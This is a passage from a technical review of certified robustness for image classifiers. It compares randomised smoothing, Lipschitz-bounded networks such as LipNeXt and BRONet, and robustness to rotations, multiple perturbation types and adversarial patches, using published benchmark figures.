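Adversarially training the smoothed classifier raised certified accuracy by 12 to 16 points without extra images. The diffusion method's advantage is less clear here. Carlini and colleagues report 74.9% certified accuracy for the earlier adversarially trained classifiers at a radius of 0.25, but Salman and colleagues, who trained them, give 81%. If the 81% figure is right, the diffusion method leads only at a radius of 0.5, by about two points.

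Part of the method's success also comes from using classifiers trained on much larger image collections. With a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, less than the 58% that Salman and colleagues reached without extra images. Fine-tuning that ResNet on denoised images raised the figure to 63.8%.

### Later results

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, combined the two approaches by placing a diffusion model in front of classifiers already trained for smoothing. After removing the noise, they apply a second, local round of smoothing. They report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best of their baselines. The gain over DRT's 39.8% is smaller, at about 13 points, but still large.

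Work from 2025 mostly refines the diffusion approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean photographs the classifier was trained on. The eight-point gain from fine-tuning the wide ResNet suggests this mismatch matters. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses several guided denoising steps and takes an extra vote over repeated runs. On ImageNet, raising the number of these votes from one to five increased certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The evaluation used only 250 photographs, so chance could shift the results by up to about six points.

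*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level σ vary between images, because low noise gives better accuracy and high noise allows larger certified radii. But the radius formula holds only if σ is the same before and after the attack, so a method that chooses σ for each image also needs a proof that an attacker cannot change the choice.

The highest certified accuracies on ImageNet among the results here are still 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 53.0% at 1.5. At larger radii, accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 2, where the smoothing methods certify about 30%. The networks differ, so these figures do not show how much of the gap comes from requiring a proof.

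### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An attacker who changes all d pixel values by a makes a change of Euclidean length a√d. A certificate for ℓ2 radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to

$$a = \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees the label against changes of up to 1/388 = 0.0026 in every value, or about 0.66 of a grey level. The usual ImageNet attack changes each value by up to four grey levels, and covering it would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6 even if every copy got the same label.

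Salman and colleagues used this conversion on their own networks. The table compares their results with the best certified accuracies from interval training and SortNet, which hold with certainty instead of with high probability.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed | Smoothing | Other certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 | 68.2% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 | about 25% | 41.78% |
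| ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.52 | 38.2% | – |

(The 25% is their certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75.)

At 2/255, smoothing does slightly better, though Salman and colleagues chose their best network from a set that included some trained with extra images. At 8/255, it does much worse. The ImageNet figure is far above the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues certified with intervals on much smaller photographs at the same radius, but that radius is a quarter of the usual one.

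### Whether other noise could do better

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it spreads equally in every direction. Other noise works for other norms, such as Laplace noise for ℓ1. Cohen and colleagues suspected that some noise distribution might give similarly natural guarantees for norms in general, but three papers from 2020 showed that ℓ∞ is much harder.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered noise of any distribution. They require it to protect every possible base classifier, so that whenever the top label leads the runner-up by more than a share γ of the votes, no ℓ∞ change up to ε can alter the answer. The average squared noise per pixel value must then be at least

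$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an allowed change shifts the noise enough for someone to notice. Some base classifier could then detect the shift, and the change would overturn its vote. The noise must therefore look nearly the same before and after every allowed change.
2. Hiding a change takes noise whose spread in that direction is proportional to the length of the change.
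3. The longest changes in an ℓ∞ ball have length ε√d, and at least d/2 of them are at right angles to one another.
4. Adding up the squared noise over those directions gives a total proportional to ε²d², or ε²d per pixel value.

An ℓ2 ball extends a distance ε in every direction, so the same calculation gives only ε² per value, regardless of image size.

Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞. This is true of how the noise grows with d, but there is a large gap in the constant factor. For ε = 4/255 and a lead of 0.8 (90% against 10%), their theorem requires typical noise of only 0.12 on an ImageNet photograph, while Gaussian smoothing would need about 4.8, roughly 40 times as much. Networks still classify well with noise of 0.12, so the theorem alone does not rule out a useful certificate at this image size.

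*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that if the noise is drawn independently for each pixel value from one distribution, no choice of distribution gives a better dependence on d than Gaussian noise. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) restrict the information used in the proof instead. They show that a certificate that uses only how often each label wins under noise cannot give useful accuracy in high dimension at ℓ∞ radii above some constant times 1/√d.

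Larger photographs can often tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so doubling a photograph's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore need not reduce certified ℓ∞ accuracy if the object is still recognisable after averaging. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low at 8/255, so smoothing performs poorly at the usual ℓ∞ radii even on small images.

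These limits do not apply to proofs that use the structure of a particular network, such as those for SortNet. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds the noise in a lower-dimensional space, after removing image features that carry little information but could be used by an attacker. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions and proves an ℓ2 radius for the full image.

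## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Randomised smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies to certify one photograph, and each certificate has a small chance of being false. A network whose scores provably cannot change quickly as the image changes avoids both problems. A single pass through it gives a label and a radius within which no attack can change that label. SortNet works this way for ℓ∞ attacks, but most of this research concerns ℓ2 attacks.

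### From a margin to a radius

Let F be the function that turns an image into a list of class scores. Its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert_2 \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of images. Let m be the margin, the highest score minus the second highest. Lowering one score by t and raising another by t reduces the gap between them by 2t, but moves the list of scores by a distance of only √2·t. A change δ to the image can therefore reduce the margin by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the label stays the same for every change shorter than

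$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The usual test radius is 36/255, or 0.141. With L = 1, certifying an image at that radius requires a margin of 0.141 × 1.414, or about 0.20. If "cat" scores 0.9 and the runner-up "dog" scores 0.6, the margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.21, or 54/255, so the image is certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

These are small changes. An attacker limited to a Euclidean length of 36/255 can change one pixel value by 36 grey levels, 100 values by 3.6 levels each, or every value in an ImageNet crop by less than a tenth of a level.

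A large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is also small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but a change of length 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, which gives it a certified radius of 0.24.

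### Multiplying the layers' bounds

Computing L exactly is intractable for an ordinary network, so researchers usually compute an upper bound by multiplying the constants of its layers. The constant of a layer that computes Wx + b is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can be far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the bounds is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of more than a million, which makes the certified radius more than a million times too small. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

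Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They satisfy WᵀW = I, which means they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Any product of them is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact at any depth.

### LiResNet and BRONet

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, reported the first certificates without a probability of error for full-size ImageNet photographs. Their network, LiResNet, uses a different residual block from an ordinary ResNet. An ordinary block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers and an activation. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the usual bound for the block is 2, but the block reaches that bound only when the change in g(x) points in the same direction as the change in x. Unrelated directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, and when the two changes are at right angles,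 the block stretches the change in x by only about √2. Over 12 blocks, the usual bound is 4,096 and the more typical stretch is about 64.

LiResNet uses a single convolution for the residual branch g and applies the activation after the addition. The sum is then one linear map, so its Lipschitz constant can be estimated directly. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, increasing the depth from 6 blocks to 18 raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. An ordinary ResNet stayed at about 60%, while a plain convolutional network fell from 64.0% to 59.2% at 12 blocks and failed to train at 18.

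LiResNet's matrices are not orthogonal. Its training loss keeps the stretch low by giving every wrong label a bonus before computing the cross-entropy:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(f_y)}{\sum_i \exp(f_i + \varepsilon_i K_{yi})}$$

Here f_i is the score of label i, y is the correct label, and K_yi bounds how fast the gap between the scores of y and i can change. The bonus ε_i K_yi is the most that an attacker with radius ε_i could shift that gap in label i's favour. The radius ε_i is zero while label i outscores the correct one, then grows with the certified radius until it reaches a set limit. An earlier loss gave a bonus only to the runner-up, which works poorly with many classes because the runner-up keeps changing. Early in training, the runner-up changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images on TinyImageNet, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

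BRONet, by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, has exactly orthogonal layers in most of the network. Each is a reflection built from an unrestricted matrix V:

$$W = I - 2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

This formula reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. BRONet applies it separately to each spatial frequency of the image to make convolutions orthogonal. Lai and colleagues also argue that a network with a small L cannot give every image a large margin, so their loss puts less weight on images whose margin is already large.

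On ImageNet, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, these changes raised certified accuracy to 37.6%, from 35.3% in the BRONet paper's own run of LiResNet. The new loss added 1.3 points, and the orthogonal layers and a new pooling step added 0.5 points each. Adding two million generated images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy to 40.7%.

### LipNeXt

The LiResNet and BRONet models for ImageNet have fewer than 100 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (ICLR 2026) trained networks with up to two billion.

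An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which generally makes an orthogonal matrix X lose its orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X\exp(\Delta), \qquad \Delta^{\top} = -\Delta$$

The optimiser computes Δ from the part of the gradient that is compatible with keeping the weights orthogonal. The exponential of Δ is orthogonal. In two dimensions, it is a rotation by a small angle, so training turns the weights without stretching them.

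Exact matrix exponentials take too much computation for large networks, so LipNeXt uses I + Δ + ½Δ² when the update is small and adds further terms when it is larger. For a rotation of 0.035 radians, the three-term formula stretches vectors by about two parts in ten million, so ten thousand such steps would stretch them by about 0.2%. LipNeXt therefore replaces each updated matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

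LipNeXt also needs a way to combine information from different parts of the image. An ordinary convolution does not preserve length. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. LipNeXt instead shifts a sixteenth of the channels one position up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right, and leaves the rest in place. Values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. This only rearranges the values, so the length cannot change.

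Hu and colleagues state a theorem that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions on a single channel that preserve every length. There is a short argument for this:

1. Two images with one bright pixel each, in different places, are at right angles. A linear map that preserves lengths must keep them at right angles.
2. The filter turns each bright pixel into a copy of its own weights. Choose the two pixels so that the copies overlap only where the last non-zero weight of one meets the first non-zero weight of the other.
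3. The inner product of the copies is then the product of those two weights, which is not zero. A filter with more than one non-zero weight therefore fails.

The argument works only if the image is wide enough that the copies don't also meet around the edge. The published proof has a gap here, and the theorem is false for very small images. For example, on a row of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve every length. The gap does not affect the certificates, which only require that shifts preserve length. BRONet's convolutions avoid the restriction by mixing channels.

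A full LipNeXt block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^{\top}\,\mathcal{S}(R(X+p)) + b\big)$$

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, 𝒮 is the shift, and b is a learned constant. R lets the network choose which combinations of channels to move. The learned values p mark each position, which helps because the wraparound hides where the edges are. Without any shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, which suggests that some must stay in place to preserve information about position.

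The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so each block exactly preserves the length of any sufficiently small change. A ReLU would erase any part of the change that falls on a negative input.

After the last block, LipNeXt reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values, so values of 3 and −4 become 5. This preserves the overall length of the features, whereas averaging would let positive and negative values cancel. The pooling can bring the features of two images closer together but never move them further apart, so L stays at most 1.

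### Results on ImageNet

The networks in the last two columns are separate ones, trained for the larger radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Clean | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
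| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt brings improvements of 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. The 3-point improvement holds only against networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The 8-point improvement is over the much smaller LiResNet, because the table has no BRONet result at radius 1. The 4.7-point improvement in clean accuracy over the best BRONet is more convincing.

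LipNeXt is also efficient to train for its size. On eight GPUs, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. Its matrix multiplications work in a fast 16-bit format, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

### Extra images on CIFAR-10

Larger networks did not always certify more images on CIFAR-10.

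| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
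| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its size raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that in still larger networks, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to robust overfitting. Training with generated images prevented this drop, and the largest network then did best at every radius.

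At similar size and without extra images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. Generated images added 6 to 12 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, so on this dataset they made more difference than the choice of design. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. If that holds for larger sets, each further gain of that size would need twice as many new images as the one before.

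### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues also varied the size of the network on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1. One series kept 32 blocks and increased the width (the number of channels), and the other kept 2,048 channels and increased the depth. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Parameters (approximate) | Wider, 32 blocks | Deeper, 2,048 channels |
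|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 channels: 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 blocks: 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128 million | 1,456 channels: 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 blocks: 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 million | 2,048 channels: 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 blocks: 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 million | 2,896 channels: 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 blocks: 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 channels: 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 blocks: 47.5 / 26.8 |

Doubling the number of parameters by widening the network added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the depth helped less each time and eventually stopped helping. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best, but the differences were small (28.6% to 30.0% for depths from 8 to 128).

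On all 1,000 classes, the one-billion-parameter network certifies 21.1%, nearly nine points less than on 400. In 2023, Hu and colleagues also found that going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered LiResNet's clean and certified accuracy by about 30 points each, but an ordinary network's accuracy by only about 10. A certified network has to keep a wide margin between every pair of classes, which gets harder as the number of classes grows.

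### Errors in the certifier

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The software can also underestimate a layer's largest stretch, because the usual power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early and underestimates the stretch of each of 12 layers by a factor of 1.05, the radius it reports is about 80% too large.

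Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found a serious failure in the original code for GloRo, the training method on which LiResNet builds. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. LipNeXt's orthogonal matrices don't need the power method, but Brau and colleagues point out that its low-precision training makes the bound depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Nothing suggests that LipNeXt's published figures are wrong. Still, a "deterministic" certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is faulty, which weakens the argument that smoothing's 0.1% chance of error makes it unsuitable for security.

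### How far the proofs reach on photographs

LipNeXt shows that robustness can be proved without sampling for a two-billion-parameter network on ImageNet photographs. But the network's accuracy on clean images is only 57.0%, about 25 points below the average of the ordinary ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison.

Smoothing still certifies more photographs. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues' diffusion method reached 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. The main advantage of Lipschitz networks is speed. Hu and colleagues used LiResNet to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, while smoothing takes about two minutes or more per image.

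Larger networks alone are unlikely to close the gap in accuracy. Going from one to two billion parameters raised accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 54.3% would take about 25 more doublings, or tens of millions of times as many parameters. A radius of 1 is also far below the 6.1 needed to cover the usual ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet.

Two publications from October 2026 suggest that the field has advanced little since LipNeXt. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* still lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best methods against ℓ2 attacks, and the tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes no newer network for ImageNet.

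Better architectures and more data might help, but the vision transformer, which has the highest accuracy under attack on ImageNet, is hard to certify this way. Its attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so their slope has no upper limit. Hu and colleagues tried replacements for attention with a bounded slope on CIFAR-10, and the best reached a certified accuracy of 63.3% at 36/255, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet. More data may be the easier option. Large collections of captioned photographs have already helped adversarial training on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues have not yet trained LipNeXt on them.

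## Image changes outside the guaranteed set

All the attacks and proofs so far limit the attacker to a small ball of pixel changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that the choice of norm and radius is a modelling assumption. The practical value of a guarantee therefore depends on which changes real attackers make and how much robustness carries over to changes outside the ball.

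### Whether real attackers face a norm limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make an unnoticeable change, and found none. Somebody streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. In the field's common example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars, the attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it.

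In a "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier. The 2017 wide ResNet misclassified 12.7% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs after adversarial training and 4.8% after ordinary training, so the attacker would need about eight attempts on average instead of 21. People did something similar to Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, by posting photographs of other objects that fooled it.

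Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees with the others on this point in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. The RobustBench record holder for CIFAR-10 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. If an ordinary classifier has 99.5% and 0%, the robust network gets more images right overall once attackers alter more than about 7% of them. This assumes that attackers change each pixel by at most 8/255, which the critics doubt.

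Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would work more widely. The networks that solved it best were trained directly on the ball, and they did not seem to generalise.

### The norm ball as a minimum test

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that norm limits are a poor match for real threats. But they argue that a classifier that fails within those limits will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, and that an exact limit lets other researchers test and refute a claim.

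In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues likewise call norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They add that nobody can write down the set of all images that look alike to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both at once.

The minimum-test argument is sound when the attacker can make every change in the ball, because worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the set of allowed changes grows. Somebody who uploads a picture to a website can make all of these changes. It is less clear that somebody who puts a sticker on a road sign can, since they do not control every pixel the camera records. A classifier could therefore fail the norm-ball test and still resist stickers. The argument also weakens at radii where some changes inside the ball make a picture's original label incorrect.

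### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested changes that can happen by accident. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations on each image (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them.

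| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ PGD | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ PGD | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
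| ImageNet | worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks raised worst-case accuracy by only three points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 25 points on MNIST. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network lost the most accuracy under shifts, falling to 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. The ImageNet tests included no ℓ∞-trained network.

Robust optimisation worked much better when it trained against rotations and shifts directly. In the "worst of ten" rows, the trainer drew ten random rotations and shifts of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues also classified each incoming image by a vote over the network's predictions for several random transformations of it. Together, the two methods raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

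Gradient attacks were weaker than random guessing. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift left accuracy at 62.69%, while the worst of ten random guesses reduced it to 20.13%. The loss has many low peaks where gradient steps get stuck, so the tight clustering of losses that Mądry and colleagues found for ℓ∞ attacks does not extend to rotations. A rotation and shift involve only three numbers, so a nearly exhaustive search is possible.

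### A simple model of the conflict

Training against one kind of change can increase vulnerability to another, as the MNIST results show. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this is unavoidable for some data. They use the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the first feature is fairly reliable and the many others are weak.

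With the same values as before and 10,000 weak features, one attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06 (an ℓ∞ limit). Another may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 (an ℓ1 limit).

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |

The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget to move the first feature from 1 to −1. If it spreads the same budget over the weak features instead, it moves their average by only 0.0002.

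No other classifier avoids the conflict, for the following reason:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker takes a positive example and shifts its weak features until they lean towards the negative class. The first feature still usually points to the positive class.
2. The ℓ1 attacker takes a negative example and reverses its first feature, which now usually points to the positive class. The weak features still lean towards the negative class.
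3. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier answers "positive" equally often for both. Each such answer is right for the first example and wrong for the second.
4. The same holds with the classes swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, and their average is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between ℓ∞ changes and rotations or shifts. If the features lie on a grid, a shift can move the reliable feature to any of N places among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores all those places depends on weak features that the ℓ∞ attacker controls. The average error is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

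### Several kinds of change on CIFAR-10

Photographs have more than one reliable feature, so the conflict should be milder. Tramèr and Boneh measured it on 1,000 test images with the 2017 wide ResNet design. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 (half the usual size), an ℓ1 limit of about 7.8, and rotations and shifts like those above. In the last two columns, the attacker picks the more damaging of two attacks for each image. The final row shows results for networks trained on whichever of those two attacks gave the higher loss.

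| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Both attacks in the column | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The networks trained on a single attack reached 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. If the two defences did not conflict, a network trained on both attacks could have scored up to 66.2% in the third column and 71.0% in the fourth. It scored about five points lower in each column, a much smaller gap than in the simple model. With only 1,000 images, each score could be off by about three points by chance.

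The table also shows that robustness to one type of attack sometimes carried over to another. Training only on ℓ1 attacks gave 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Training only on ℓ∞ attacks gave much less protection against ℓ1 attacks.

The networks trained on two attacks classified every training image correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorised more because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because the network learned to mask its gradients.

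An attacker can also combine two weaker changes, such as a smaller rotation followed by smaller pixel changes. For a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks is no more effective than using the stronger one alone. If one attack lowers the score by 3 and the other by 2, combining them at half strength lowers it by 2.5. This reasoning doesn't apply to rotations, because they aren't changes added to the image. On CIFAR-10, combining rotations with ℓ∞ changes reduced the best network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Training against a list of attacks can therefore leave a network vulnerable to mixtures of them.

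### Attacks that training never used

A defender rarely knows the full list of attacks in advance. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types on networks adversarially trained on 100 ImageNet classes. According to Tramèr and Boneh's summary, the result shows that networks trained on one type of change are not robust to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues stress that such tests need a wide range of attack sizes, because even a weak defence may appear robust if a test uses only very small changes.

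The same group, Kang, Sun and colleagues, then built ImageNet-UA, a test that includes four new attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), they report that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training, and that the usual ℓ∞ tests measure only a narrow part of robustness.

Training against attacks in one norm probably gives some robustness to attacks in others. Wang and colleagues' large ImageNet network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, also resisted many ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. It is less clear whether this robustness extends to changes in shape or colour.

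*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) made the broadest comparison, testing 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included norm-bounded changes, colour changes, elastic distortions and changes to the image's JPEG compression. Average accuracy had improved over the years, but every network did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. Accuracy can fall below chance because an attacker can push a network towards wrong answers.

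This worst-case score depends on a single attack. A network with 60% accuracy under 179 attacks and 5% under the last one has a worst-case score of 5%, although its average is almost 60%. The finding therefore shows that each network had at least one serious weakness, but does not show that it failed generally. Such a weakness matters more if real attackers can use the strongest settings and still get what they want from the image.

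Leading CIFAR-10 networks still had a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case accuracy in 2026, according to Talluri, though this figure comes from one researcher's own testing software. Talluri also describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that keeps training a network as new attacks appear. The method preserves more of the network's robustness to earlier attacks, but offers no guarantee against types of attack the network has not yet been trained on.

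### Photographs from a different source

A classifier can also fail without an attacker when new photographs differ from its training set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared such natural changes with synthetic ones. Its natural test sets include ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and sets of neighbouring video frames. Robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over to natural changes poorly or not at all. Training on larger and more varied collections of photographs was the main thing that helped.

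A norm-ball guarantee gives little reason to expect a network to do better on photographs taken from unusual angles. It covers only slightly altered copies of a given photograph, and a new photograph of a chair from above is not a small change to any training image. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks are also at a disadvantage because their clean accuracy is lower.

### Certificates for patches and rotations

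Proofs can cover other sets of changes if someone can define the set exactly. An adversarial patch is a small area in which the attacker may change the pixels freely. A patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph is about 32 pixels wide and contains 3,072 colour values. Turning the whole patch from black to white changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about 55, far beyond the ℓ2 radii that smoothing or Lipschitz networks can certify on ImageNet.

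Voting over small parts of the image gives a much simpler proof. Suppose a network classifies 224 vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide and starting one pixel to the right of the previous one, with the last ones wrapping around the edge. Each strip gets one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, all 50 votes switch from the correct label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100 votes. A lead of more than 100 therefore proves that no patch of this width, anywhere in the image, can change the label. The proof does not cover a change of even one grey level across the whole image, because it affects every strip.

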